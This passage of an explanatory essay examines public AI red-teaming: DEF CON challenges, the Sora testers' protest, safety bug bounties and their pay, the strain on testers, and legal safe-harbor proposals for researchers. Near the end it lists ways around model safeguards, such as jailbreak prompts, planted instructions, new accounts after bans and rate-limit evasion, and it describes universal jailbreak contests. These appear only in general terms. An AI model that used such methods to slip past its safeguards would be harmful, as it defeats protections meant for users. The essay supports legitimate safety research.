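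NIST does not appear to have released the Arlington report since. In November 2025 it published Amironesei, Godil and colleagues' *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, which comes from the same programme but covers the earlier pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications for the television, food and travel tests. Kennedy and colleagues, several of whom work with Humane Intelligence, described the Arlington exercise in October 2025 but gave no results. They attributed the exercise to an "undisclosed U.S. government partner".

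The four companies probably lost little, because their representatives attended and could hear about the flaws directly. Other developers could not check their own systems for the same problems, and users of NIST's framework could not read the criticism of it. A volunteer who had hoped to inform the public had no say in whether the findings were published.

### Whether such events exploit volunteers

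For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance interviewed 26 practitioners and participants and observed three public red-teaming events. The alliance had a tie to such events, since its database of AI flaws was a partner in the 2023 challenge.

A community college student who attended that challenge, identified as Zuri, worried that the companies appeared to be listening to communities but were "just harvesting data". Zuri thought participants might not understand what they were giving away, and that their data could be worth more to a company than their opinions. Zuri also saw the event as a chance to shift power and make AI development fairer.

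Part of this complaint applies less to the 2023 event, because the companies did not keep the data for themselves. The organisers removed sensitive material from the conversations and released them to researchers. But participants may still not have understood how others would use their words. The companies also received thousands of examples of failures that they would otherwise have had to pay people to produce.

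Singh and colleagues also point out that the public tests systems companies have already built but has no part in deciding what they build. Testers rarely learn what developers do with their results, and volunteers are unlikely to be told more than the contractors a company hires. One such contractor said that developers had talked about using the testers' prompts to update safety filters, but it was unclear what had changed.

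Organisers defend these events by pointing to who takes part. Besides the students, more than 60 residents of Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa, came to DEF CON in 2023. Carlos Moreno, who leads an arts nonprofit in Tulsa, asked a model about an early Oklahoma politician. It praised the man's supposed support for Native Americans and left out his role in passing racist laws. A security team in California could easily have missed this omission, which matters to Oklahoma students who use chatbots to learn history.

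Participants benefit too. One told Singh and colleagues that many of her peers planned to return to college and work on generative AI. Another interviewee valued the events because people who see how easily a model goes wrong learn not to trust it too much. But a participant in a separate event in Greenwood thought it had overwhelmed beginners, and compared it to giving "caviar to a baby". The events that teach beginners well may not find the most serious flaws.

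Governments can also make better use of the results than NIST did. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority worked with Humane Intelligence on a challenge about bias across nine countries and languages. Kennedy and colleagues, one of whom works for the authority, write that the challenge supplied data for new tests and identified problems that Singapore's government is pursuing.

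The events brought a wider range of people into testing, as the organisers say, but the critics are right that volunteers gained little influence over what companies did. The 2024 challenge came closest to a fair exchange, because participants could earn money, argue with the judges and see the documentation change. It was also the only one of the three US events where the model's developer had committed to judging each report on the spot.

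The DEF CON organisers told CyberScoop that they saw the 2023 challenge as a first step towards a nationwide workforce that earns a living by testing AI. Austin Carson, the founder of SeedAI, called it "an industry waiting to be built".

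## The Sora testers' protest and the bounties companies pay

Volunteers at DEF CON attacked chatbots for 50 minutes at a time, whereas the artists who tested Sora, OpenAI's video generator, could use it for months before its release. Some of the artists came to see their testing as work that OpenAI should pay for.

On November 26, 2024, a group of these artists protested by giving the public access to the unreleased model. They set up a page on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, where anyone could type a description and receive a video. The page sent each request to OpenAI's servers, so the artists were sharing their access, not the model itself, and OpenAI could end the protest by switching that access off.

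In an open letter to "corporate AI overlords", the artists objected that hundreds of people were doing "unpaid labor through bug testing, feedback and experimental work" for a company worth $150 billion. Jake Elwes (2024), in *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction*, reproduces the letter, in which the artists described their terms:

- About 300 artists had access.
- OpenAI had promised that they would be early testers, red teamers and creative partners.
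- They received free and unlimited use of Sora. A few could also have their films screened through a competition, for what the artists called "minimal compensation".
- OpenAI's staff had to approve every video before an artist could share it.

OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix replied that participation was "voluntary, with no obligation to provide feedback or use the tool", according to TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers*. The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024) reports that OpenAI said it required artists only to use Sora responsibly and not share confidential details. The company also promised to keep supporting artists through grants and events, according to Goldman's *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* (2024), but it did not offer them wages.

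The page stayed up for about three hours, and visitors made 217 videos. OpenAI then paused access for all early testers, including those who had not protested. Elwes writes that the protesters knew they were giving up access to Sora and to any future OpenAI programme. On December 9, less than two weeks later, OpenAI released Sora to the public in most countries where ChatGPT was available.

Fewer than 20 artists and collectives signed the original letter by name, alongside some anonymous testers. C21Media's *Sora testers leak text-to-video platform in protest, accuse OpenAI of art washing* notes that nobody knows how many of the 300 supported the leak. The group declined to answer when a reporter asked whether it feared repercussions, according to Artnet News' *Artists With Early Access to A.I. Tool Release Blistering Open Letter*.

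### Safety testing, product feedback or publicity

The artists called themselves red teamers, but OpenAI had a separate group of outside red teamers. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes testers in nine countries who tried to make Sora produce sexual, violent or deceptive videos. They tested more than 15,000 generations between September and December 2024. They found gaps in the filters, and OpenAI strengthened the filters before the release.

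The artists made more than 500,000 requests over nine months, over 30 times as many as the red teamers tested. OpenAI's main example of what it learned from them is their complaint that the visible watermark on each video got in the way of their work. In response, OpenAI let paying customers download videos without the watermark and kept a hidden record of origin in the file. This was product feedback, and acting on it may have made Sora slightly less safe, since a viewer can see a watermark at a glance but needs software to read hidden data. OpenAI also concluded that artists needed more freedom with sensitive subjects than it would allow in ChatGPT.

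Some of the artists' work did contribute to safety. OpenAI used data from their sessions, along with prompts from the red teamers and from GPT-4, to build its internal tests for nudity, election deception, self-harm and violence. Artists who never tried to break the model could still help, because blocking harmful requests also requires knowing what legitimate ones look like.

The complaint about publicity is harder to verify. A company has good reasons to check videos from an unreleased product, such as keeping harmful ones from circulating. But the same rule lets it hold back unflattering ones, and a screening of the best films is at least partly advertising. Testing can be good publicity too. Gillespie and colleagues point out that OpenAI featured its red teaming prominently when it announced Sora in February 2024.

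The artists therefore had a better case that they were doing unpaid product development than that they were doing unpaid safety testing. OpenAI replied that they could stop at any time, which shows that it did not force them to work, but not whether the exchange was fair. The artists made more than 1,600 requests each on average, and many of those were probably attempts to make art they wanted to make anyway.

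### What the companies pay for

When OpenAI launched its first bug bounty in 2023, it paid for security flaws but not for model safety problems, which researchers could report through a separate form. It argued that safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. The argument has some force, because a programmer can often repair faulty code by changing a few lines, while a model that gives dangerous advice may need more training, which can alter its other answers.

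Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported in August 2024 that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot answers. Anthropic already had a small invitation-only programme, which it was then expanding. All three of the largest companies now pay for some safety flaws:

| Programme | What earns a reward | Top award | Access and confidentiality | Main exclusions |
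|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security | Security flaws in products such as ChatGPT | $172,000 with bonuses | Independent researchers, who should disclose flaws responsibly | Safety problems that are not security flaws |
| OpenAI safety | AI agents that attackers can hijack, leaks of company secrets, ways around account controls | $7,500 | Public; no non-disclosure agreement announced | Jailbreaks |
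| OpenAI biology | A universal jailbreak that defeats a set biology challenge | $50,000 | Selected applicants; non-disclosure agreement | Everything outside the challenge |
| Anthropic model safety | A new jailbreak that works across set biology questions | $35,000 | Applicants and invitees with relevant experience; non-disclosure agreement | Everything outside the set questions |
| Google AI | Harmful actions by AI products, leaks of user data, theft of models | $30,000 with bonuses | Public; no non-disclosure agreement reported | Jailbreaks, false statements |

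A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets a model to answer many forbidden questions. Companies worry about it more than a trick that works once, because someone planning an attack would need help with many steps.

*OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the figures for OpenAI's security programme. The programme ordinarily pays at most $30,000 for a critical flaw, and only exceptional findings can earn a base award of up to $100,000. The technology reporter Tom Quinn gives the maximum for the safety programme. OpenAI (2026) doubled the biology award from $25,000 to $50,000 in July and turned a temporary contest into a permanent private programme.

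*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post comparing the three companies' programmes, describes Anthropic's terms. Anthropic raised its top award for a universal jailbreak from $15,000 in August 2024 to $25,000 in May 2025, and later to $35,000. The increases suggest that the company values these reports more than it used to, or that researchers now need more time to find a jailbreak.

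Google pays most for "rogue actions", in which an attacker gets an AI product to do something harmful to a user's account or data. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* lists awards of up to $20,000 for these, $15,000 for leaks of sensitive data and $5,000 for lesser problems, before bonuses. In the roughly two years before the programme launched, Google had paid about $430,000 for flaws in AI products. In 2024 it paid nearly $12 million to 660 researchers across all its bounties, so AI accounted for only a few percent of the total.

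The confidentiality terms are strictest for the most dangerous subjects. A company understandably does not want a working biology jailbreak published, but a non-disclosure agreement can also stop a researcher from telling the public that a safeguard failed. For vulnerabilities in general, Anthropic states in a policy on the bounty platform HackerOne that it supports researchers' right to disclose them publicly.

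People turned away by the private programmes can still help for free. Anthropic gives Claude users an email address for reporting jailbreaks and other safety problems. In May 2025 it also opened a public form for universal jailbreaks, with a test question to show whether the method worked. It promised to contact successful entrants within seven days, but did not explicitly promise to pay them.

### What a bounty hunter earns per hour

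In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack its new Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters trained on artificial examples generated from written rules about what Claude should and should not help with. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that in Anthropic's own tests, 86 percent of jailbreak attempts succeeded against an unguarded model and 4.4 percent against the guarded one. Participants in the challenge had to get past eight levels of questions about chemical weapons.

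HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part between February 3 and 10 and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the model. Four teams passed every level and shared $55,000. One team used a universal jailbreak, another used a nearly universal one, and the other two needed several methods.

The number of messages gives a rough idea of the time involved. Suppose that a participant needed 45 seconds on average to write a message and read the answer:

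- **Total time:** 300,000 × 45 seconds = 3,750 hours, or about 11 hours per participant.
- **Average pay:** $55,000 ÷ 3,750 hours = about $15 per hour.

If each exchange took 90 seconds, the average would fall to about $7 per hour, close to the value of the DEF CON prizes. Both estimates leave out time participants spent thinking and reading away from the keyboard, so the true average was probably lower.

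The four winning teams received an average of $13,750 each, and everyone else received nothing. If each team was one person, 335 of the 339 participants, or 99 percent, worked for free.

Most participants go unpaid because companies award prizes for results rather than time spent. The company sets the amount in advance, so more participants can give it more testing without necessarily raising its costs. Some prizes also go only to the first person to succeed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), for example, offered $25,000 to the first researcher with a universal jailbreak.

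The unsuccessful attempts are also useful to the company because they are evidence that its safeguards work. Before the public challenge, Anthropic ran a private bounty on a prototype of the same system. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* counts that bounty among the main tests of how well the system worked and estimates that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on it. The top award was $15,000, so one full award would have come to less than $5 per hour of their time.

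A skilled bounty hunter may still find the attempt worthwhile. Someone with a 1 percent chance of winning OpenAI's $50,000 biology award can expect $500 on average, or $12.50 per hour for a 40-hour attempt. But 99 out of 100 such attempts would earn nothing, so bounties suit people who already have a salary or who would do the work for fun or reputation.

### Pay, secrecy and strain

Companies can avoid this lottery by paying red teamers for their time. Gillespie and colleagues describe a shift in data work from company employees to outside suppliers, often overseas, which lowers costs but leaves workers with less job security and fewer protections. They compare red teaming to content moderation, or removing harmful posts from social media, which companies outsourced similarly. Their essay draws on earlier research and gives no wage figures, so it better supports a warning about where the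 job may be heading than a claim about what most red teamers earn.

Content moderation and red teaming also expose people to disturbing material. A moderator sees what somebody else posted, while a red teamer has to imagine what a harasser or terrorist might want and play that person to get the model to produce it. The red teamer then records how bad the answer is and starts again. In *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues call this "interactional labor".

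Pendse and colleagues report that some red teamers have suffered from guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. Others have experienced moral injury, the distress of having acted against one's own values. To explain why a conversation with a machine could cause such distress, they cite a virtual reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. Participants gave electric shocks to a virtual woman whenever she answered a question wrongly. They knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress, though the reaction was weaker when they communicated with her only through text.

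The evidence does not show how common such harm is. Much of the argument in *When Testing AI Tests Us* relies on comparing red teamers with moderators, soldiers and slaughterhouse workers, whose jobs are clearly different. Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that red teamers in an Anthropic study felt positively about their tasks. The two papers are not fully independent, since Jina Suh of Microsoft Research worked on both.

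Secrecy can make the strain worse. Gillespie et al. write that support from colleagues, family and friends is among the most effective protections, but a tester who has signed a non-disclosure agreement may not be free to discuss the work. Some testers also keep quiet to spare the people close to them.

Pendse and colleagues argue that employers have a duty to protect red teamers, just as they must protect workers from other hazards. They note that OpenAI's guidance on outside red teaming recommends mental health resources, fair compensation and informed consent. But volunteers and bounty hunters have no employer, and they get only the help that organisers choose to provide. The DEF CON organisers had therapists on call in 2023 and took it as a good sign that nobody visited them, but Gillespie and colleagues object that people who need help often don't ask for it.

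### Whether bounties reward the right flaws

OpenAI's top award for a security flaw is 23 times its top award under the safety programme. This is partly because companies were already paying hackers to report security flaws instead of exploiting them before chatbots existed. But the gap also gives skilled researchers a strong reason to look for ways into OpenAI's accounts rather than ways its agents might harm users.

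*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues that safety bounty programmes are too narrow. OpenAI and Google do not pay for jailbreaks under their public programmes, and their private ones cover only a few subjects and admit mainly experienced people. The post also objects to OpenAI's rule that attacks using planted text must work at least half the time.

When the post appeared, OpenAI's safety programme had rewarded six reports, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The post's author thinks the most likely explanation is that the products were already fairly robust. Two other possibilities are that too few people knew about the programme and that OpenAI was rejecting reports to save money. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because OpenAI does not publish what it rejected or why.

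Flaws that harm people gradually are even less likely to earn a reward. At DEF CON, a volunteer found a chatbot giving a flattering account of a racist Oklahoma politician. Someone who reported a similar answer to any of the programmes above would probably receive nothing, because it doesn't leak data, let anyone hijack an account or help anyone build a weapon.

Companies can reply that if they paid for every bad answer, they would receive more reports than they could handle. On October 1, 2026, Google suspended most of its bounty for open-source software because of "a significant rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which are not valid". It plans to redesign the programme and give an update in early 2027 (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Google had already warned in March that it was receiving many AI-generated reports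 of trivial or imaginary bugs (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

Checking reports costs money even when the company pays no reward. If one report in 20 is valid and each takes half an hour to check, staff spend ten hours for every flaw they confirm. A person using AI tools can send hundreds of reports in the hope that one will earn a reward, and the company bears most of the cost of the others.

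The suspension is only indirect evidence about chatbot safety, because the programme covered ordinary software flaws and Google's AI bounty remained open. The 2024 DEF CON challenge is a closer comparison. Its organisers received so many reports that they stopped paying for single jailbreaks within a day.

The private biology bounties limit the problem by using a fixed list of questions. Staff can tell fairly quickly whether a method gets answers to all of them, which is probably one reason the largest safety awards are for this kind of flaw. But a fixed list cannot reveal a danger the company did not think to include.

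The forum post suggests using AI to grade reports, so that companies could accept more kinds of flaw without hiring many more reviewers. It also recommends publishing examples of accepted and rejected reports, which would save honest researchers time. Neither measure would stop people from sending automated reports in bulk, and an AI grader could accept a convincing but imaginary flaw.

OpenAI has tried to attract better reports by paying more for them. A month after Google's suspension, OpenAI raised the midpoints of its security rewards for medium, high and critical flaws more than fourfold on average. Researchers can now earn a bonus for a high-quality report, such as one with a reliable demonstration of the flaw, and a loyalty scheme offers larger bonuses to members in higher tiers. These changes favour experienced researchers over people who send reports in bulk, but they apply only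 to security flaws.

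## The 2024 call for a safe harbor

People who enter a bug bounty have the company's permission to attack its products within the published rules. A researcher who wants to study a topic the bounties exclude, such as bias, usually has only an ordinary account and its terms of service. In March 2024, 23 researchers, most of them at American universities, argued that under these terms, people who test AI in the public interest risked bans and lawsuits. They asked companies for a safe harbor, a promise not to punish good-faith research.

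### What the contracts prohibited

An AI company's usage policy lists what people may not do with its models, and its terms of service make the policy part of a contract. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the terms of popular systems prohibited much of the work that safety testing requires. For example, a researcher testing whether a chatbot can be talked into writing hate speech has to try to make it do so. The usage policy prohibits the attempt whatever its purpose, and a company that notices can close the researcher's account or sue.

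Companies wrote these rules to stop abuse, and several publicly welcomed outside testing. OpenAI wrote in its publication policy that it was "important for the broader world to be able to evaluate our research and products". Longpre and colleagues emailed OpenAI to ask whether researchers were exempt from its usage policy but received no reply.

They compared the policies of seven companies as of early 2024:

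| Company | Legal protection for outside testing | Explains why it blocked a request | Allows appeals against penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and "academic model safety research" | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research, at its own discretion | No | No |
| Meta | Security research, at its own discretion | No | No |
| Cohere | Permits stress testing, but makes no legal promise | No | No |
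| Google | None | In part | No |
| Inflection | None | In part | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | Yes |

No company protected every kind of good-faith testing. Most of the protection covered conventional security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account. Anthropic and Meta also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so a company embarrassed by a finding could judge the person who published it. The entry for Google is doubtful because Longpre and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that the company has a safe harbor for security research.

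### Suspensions, lawsuits and fear

Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and, most often, Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. Readers therefore can't tell how many suspensions there were, or whether the companies had other reasons for them.

The paper does describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and one of its 23 authors. Southen had investigated what he and Gary Marcus called, in an article, a "visual plagiarism problem" in Midjourney's image generator. Unlike a bounty hunter, who may be paid, Southen was paying the company whose product he tested. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds can quickly cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account is hard when the company has also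 blocked the researcher's credit card and email address.

Midjourney had also updated its terms to threaten legal action. It warned users that if they knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". An artist who prompts the system for copyrighted images to show that it will produce them could reasonably read this as a threat.

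Longpre and colleagues report no lawsuit against anyone for testing the safety of an AI model. Two later accounts of the legal risks, by CyberScoop and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, don't describe one either. The nearest example in the 2024 paper comes from a copyright case. After the *New York Times* sued OpenAI, the company asked the court to dismiss the suit and alleged that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT to obtain its evidence. The episode is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat an academic, because the company was defending itself against a large business, but it shows that an AI company was willing to describe unwelcome prompting as hacking.

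Fear of a lawsuit can change research even if nobody sues. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 news report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying X, formerly Twitter, because they feared legal action by Elon Musk. From conversations with colleagues who test AI, they describe several similar effects:

- Some researchers wait for someone else to try a method first and see whether the company reacts.
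- Some choose milder attacks, or test text when images would be more revealing.
- Some share a finding only with close contacts, which leaves the public and other developers uninformed.

These conversations were informal, and the paper gives no count of how many people changed their plans. The group also points out that its sample consists of people who decided to do the research anyway. The sample left out anyone the rules had scared off completely, so the conversations could understate the problem. But the participants were also campaigning to change the rules, so they had some reason to emphasise the problem.

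Researchers' choice of models offers slightly firmer evidence. Much independent testing used Meta's Llama 2, in part because researchers could run it on their own computers, without an account that a company could close. OpenAI's models were also popular, and the group found that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. Researchers may therefore have learned less about models from stricter companies.

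### The laws that worry researchers

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main American law against hacking. It prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond what the owner has authorised, and it allows the owner to sue and the government to prosecute. An AI company could argue that it authorised people to chat with its model but not to trick it. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that applying the law to such tricks is legally complicated.

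In 2022, the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people under this law for good-faith security research. The department defined such research as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to improve security or safety. The policy does not stop a company from suing AI researchers, and it covers security flaws, which may not include a biased or false answer. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

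Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film disc. Software is copyrighted too, so the section can apply to someone who breaks a lock to inspect a program. Companies can sue over violations, and wilful violations for profit can be crimes. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the US Copyright Office, can exempt particular uses. Security researchers have an exemption, but it may not cover research into biased or otherwise harmful answers from AI models.

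A company can also sue a researcher simply for breaking its terms of service, which are a contract.

### The two safe harbors

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies voluntarily make two sets of promises. The legal safe harbor would protect researchers who follow the company's published rules for reporting flaws. The company would promise to:

- treat their research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act
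- make no claim against them under section 1201 for getting around its safeguards
- waive any terms of service that would forbid the research, but only for the purpose of that research
- make it known that they acted in good faith if somebody else takes legal action against them.

These promises would protect researchers from lawsuits by the company but not from criminal prosecution. In some places it is illegal to generate certain images even to test a safeguard, and no company can waive that law. The group recommended that governments provide guidance and, where appropriate, protection for such tests.

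The technical safe harbor deals with account suspensions. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, even when the results might hurt its interests. It would also offer a fair appeals process and restore any account it had wrongly closed.

In return, researchers would agree to test only the systems the company had listed and to avoid disrupting them or harming users. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across other people's data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies.

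Who applies the definition of good faith matters more than the definition itself. Under the proposal, the company would no longer have the final say. If a dispute over the legal safe harbor went to court, the researcher would have to show that the work had followed the rules. Suspensions happen too fast for courts, so the group suggested two other arrangements for them.

One proposal is for universities, nonprofits or a public body to approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would have its own access keys and answer for any misuse of them. The University of Michigan had already played a similar role for researchers who wanted data on users of Meta's social media platforms.

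The other is an appeal after the suspension, combined with advance registration. The process would work as follows:

1. A researcher registers a name, an institution, an access key, the sensitive topics to be tested and a timetable.
2. When the company's monitoring flags an account, staff look for a matching registration. If there is none, they can suspend the account.
3. If there is one, they check whether the institution is recognised, whether the flagged requests fit the plan and whether the researcher has broken the rules on disclosure.
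4. If they are still worried, they can suspend the account and explain their reasons to the researcher's institution or supervisor.
5. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, who would work to a fixed timetable such as 30 days.

Under this system, a political scientist who had registered a study of election misinformation could explain a burst of requests for fake news stories, but not a question about nerve gas.

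### Whether attackers could claim protection

An obvious objection is that criminals would call themselves researchers. Someone caught extracting instructions for a weapon could claim they were testing the safeguards, and a company that had promised not to punish testers might hesitate to act.

Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people did, not what they called themselves. Someone who sold a jailbreak, used it to harm people or never reported it would have broken the rules and could not claim the safe harbor. Companies would keep their filters and duty to prevent misuse. Eight of the researchers added on the blog of the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, that existing rules discourage honest people from studying the weaknesses that attackers exploit.

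This is a good answer for lawsuits, because a court can examine the whole record afterward. It is weaker for suspensions, because a company that sees someone asking for help with a pathogen has to decide within minutes whether to suspend the account, before it can know whether the person will report the result. Worry about such requests has also grown since 2024, as models have become more capable in biology and hacking.

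Advance registration would give the company some information in time, but it would favour people at recognised institutions. Many of the volunteers at DEF CON would have had no university or supervisor to vouch for them. Southen, listed on the paper without an affiliation, might not have qualified either. An unaffiliated researcher could still benefit from the legal safe harbor, but would have less protection against losing an account.

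Longpre and colleagues conceded that counterarguments to their proposal needed more discussion and that its effects needed empirical study. They thought the benefits would probably outweigh any increase in misuse, but they had no results to support this because no major company had tried the full proposal.

### The open letter

The group released an open letter with the paper. The signatories asked for legal protection for good-faith research into safety, security and trustworthiness. They also asked for independent reviewers to handle researchers' applications for access, so that companies would not choose their own evaluators. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) quotes both requests.

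More than 350 researchers and advocates signed the call, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025). This indicates wide support in the field, but the signers had not necessarily lost an account or abandoned a project.

The signatories asked for something close to the promise on outside reporting that companies had made to the White House in July 2023. In a memo published about a year later, the Federation of American Scientists judged that few of the companies had kept that promise, and called on the government to act.

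OpenAI made the clearest change. In late January 2024, before the letter appeared but after reading an early draft of the proposal, it extended its safe harbor for security research to cover "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues considered this the closest any company had come to a full legal safe harbor, but found its scope ambiguous. A professor studying jailbreaks would have a strong claim to be doing academic research, but a hobbyist doing the same work might not.

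In the February 2025 Stanford brief, six of the same researchers wrote that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. The brief relied on the 2024 paper's comparison of seven companies, so it is not strong evidence about what other companies had done in the intervening year.

### The petition to the Copyright Office

Some supporters of AI research also sought legal protection that would not depend on any company's consent. In June 2023, Jonathan Weiss asked the Copyright Office for an exemption from section 1201 for research into bias in generative AI. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council (a group that lobbies for legal protection for security research) and a group of academics supported the petition. They wanted the exemption to cover research into "trustworthiness" more broadly, including discrimination, sexual images and other harmful output.

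The academics argued that researchers often have to get past barriers that might legally count as digital locks. A company may require an account, limit how many messages a user can send and block certain requests. A researcher may open a new account after a ban, get around the message limit or add text to a prompt to get it past a filter. If any of these acts counted as breaking a lock, the company could sue under section 1201. The academics said this risk added to the fear of losing an account.

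The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to the Copyright Office about the value of such research. The opponents were a software trade association, a coalition of copyright owners and the organisations behind the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They feared that a broad exemption would reach well beyond chatbots, since manufacturers were adding AI to disc players and televisions. A lawyer for the copyright owners said it could apply to "any computer under the sun". The opponents also argued that the researchers' real obstacle was their contracts with AI companies, which the Office had no power to change.

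The Register of Copyrights, who heads the U.S. Copyright Office, largely agreed with that last argument. The Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes the research as socially important and the researchers' use of the software as probably lawful under copyright, but recommends refusing the exemption for two reasons.

The Register's first reason for opposing an exemption was that it would not solve the problem. An exemption could stop a company from suing under section 1201, but it could not make the company reopen an account. In support, the Register quoted Longpre and colleagues' paper: "Legal safe harbors still do not prevent account suspensions". The researchers had written that sentence to explain why companies should offer a technical safe harbor as well.

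The second reason was more helpful to the researchers. The Register thought, on the evidence submitted, their methods probably did not break digital locks in the sense of section 1201, so they did not need an exemption.

The supporters had also drafted their request poorly. Their proposed wording covered testing authorised by the system's owner or operator. But researchers with a company's permission would not need an exemption, and the evidence concerned people without it.

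The Librarian of Congress accepted all of the Register's recommendations, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) announced that October. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomed the reasoning as "actually good news" and listed three common methods that do not violate section 1201 by themselves:

- using jailbreak prompts or planted instructions to get past a model's safeguards
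- opening a new account after a suspension or ban
- getting around limits on how quickly a user can send requests.

Harley Geiger, one of the post's two authors, had argued for the petition on behalf of the Hacking Policy Council and had some reason to present a defeat as a partial victory. Still, if a company threatened a researcher under section 1201, the researcher could now cite the Office's reasoning. That would offer less protection than an exemption, because the reasoning rested on the evidence in one proceeding and a judge might disagree with it.

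After the decision, a researcher who breaks encryption to study bias may still violate section 1201. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the terms of service also still apply. The Register suggested that Congress might wish to act, and invited researchers to try again in the next round if they could show that section 1201 was obstructing their work.

That round is now under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) set a deadline of August 24, 2026 for petitions. On October 28, the Office grouped the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. Its announcement does not list their subjects, so it is unclear whether any concerns AI research. Supporters have until December 7 to submit evidence, and opponents until February 22, 2027.

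The exemption for security researchers looks likely to be renewed, since the Office intends to renew every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which it will examine more closely. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. Without a new exemption or law, researchers who study bias would have less protection under section 1201 than security researchers until at least 2030.

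### Company terms since 2024

By early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had developed their own arrangements for outside testers, but these differed from the proposal in important ways.

OpenAI selects applicants for a network of outside red teamers, CyberScoop reports. The company commissions each project and decides who works on it, and some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. It also takes applications for a separate programme on safety and misuse. People in these programmes have permission to test, but only after OpenAI has chosen them. The 2024 proposal was mainly for people who wanted to pursue their own questions.

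Anthropic's disclosure policy defines good-faith security research as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a flaw to report. Researchers may do only the minimum needed to prove that the flaw exists. That limit works for conventional security flaws, which a single demonstration can prove, but is a poor fit for research on bias, because a researcher may need thousands of answers to show that a model treats two groups differently.

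The policy also asks researchers not to reveal a flaw until Anthropic gives notice, although the company says it only wants to coordinate the timing. The 2024 proposal would normally let researchers publish once the agreed period had passed, whether or not the company was ready.

The 2024 comparison remains the most detailed account of Google's and Meta's terms, which may have changed since. Google's newer AI bounty excludes jailbreaks. Meta's protection covered privacy and security flaws in Llama 2, including ways to extract its training data. Researchers could test Llama 2 on their own machines without risking an account, though Meta could end their licence if they used the model's output in intellectual property litigation. The comparison did not include xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot.

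None of the terms described here gives researchers the independent appeal that Longpre and colleagues wanted. OpenAI had an appeals process in 2024, but the company decided those appeals itself.

### HackerOne's framework

In January 2026, HackerOne published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that any of its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it recognises good-faith AI research as authorised, according to HackerOne (2026). The company also agrees not to take legal action, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports researchers if a third party makes a claim against them. It can display a banner on its HackerOne profile to tell researchers that it has adopted the promise.

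These promises closely resemble the legal safe harbor proposed in 2024. The announcement does not mention independent review of suspensions, which was central to the proposed technical safe harbor. HackerOne had earlier asked the Justice Department to explain how the department's 2022 policy applied to AI. Cohen told CyberScoop that, without further guidance, it was important for the industry to do the groundwork itself.

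HackerOne's announcement names no company that has adopted the framework. It lists Anthropic among HackerOne's customers, but being a customer does not commit a company to the framework. HackerOne also has a commercial interest in it, since HackerOne sells bug bounties and AI red teaming.

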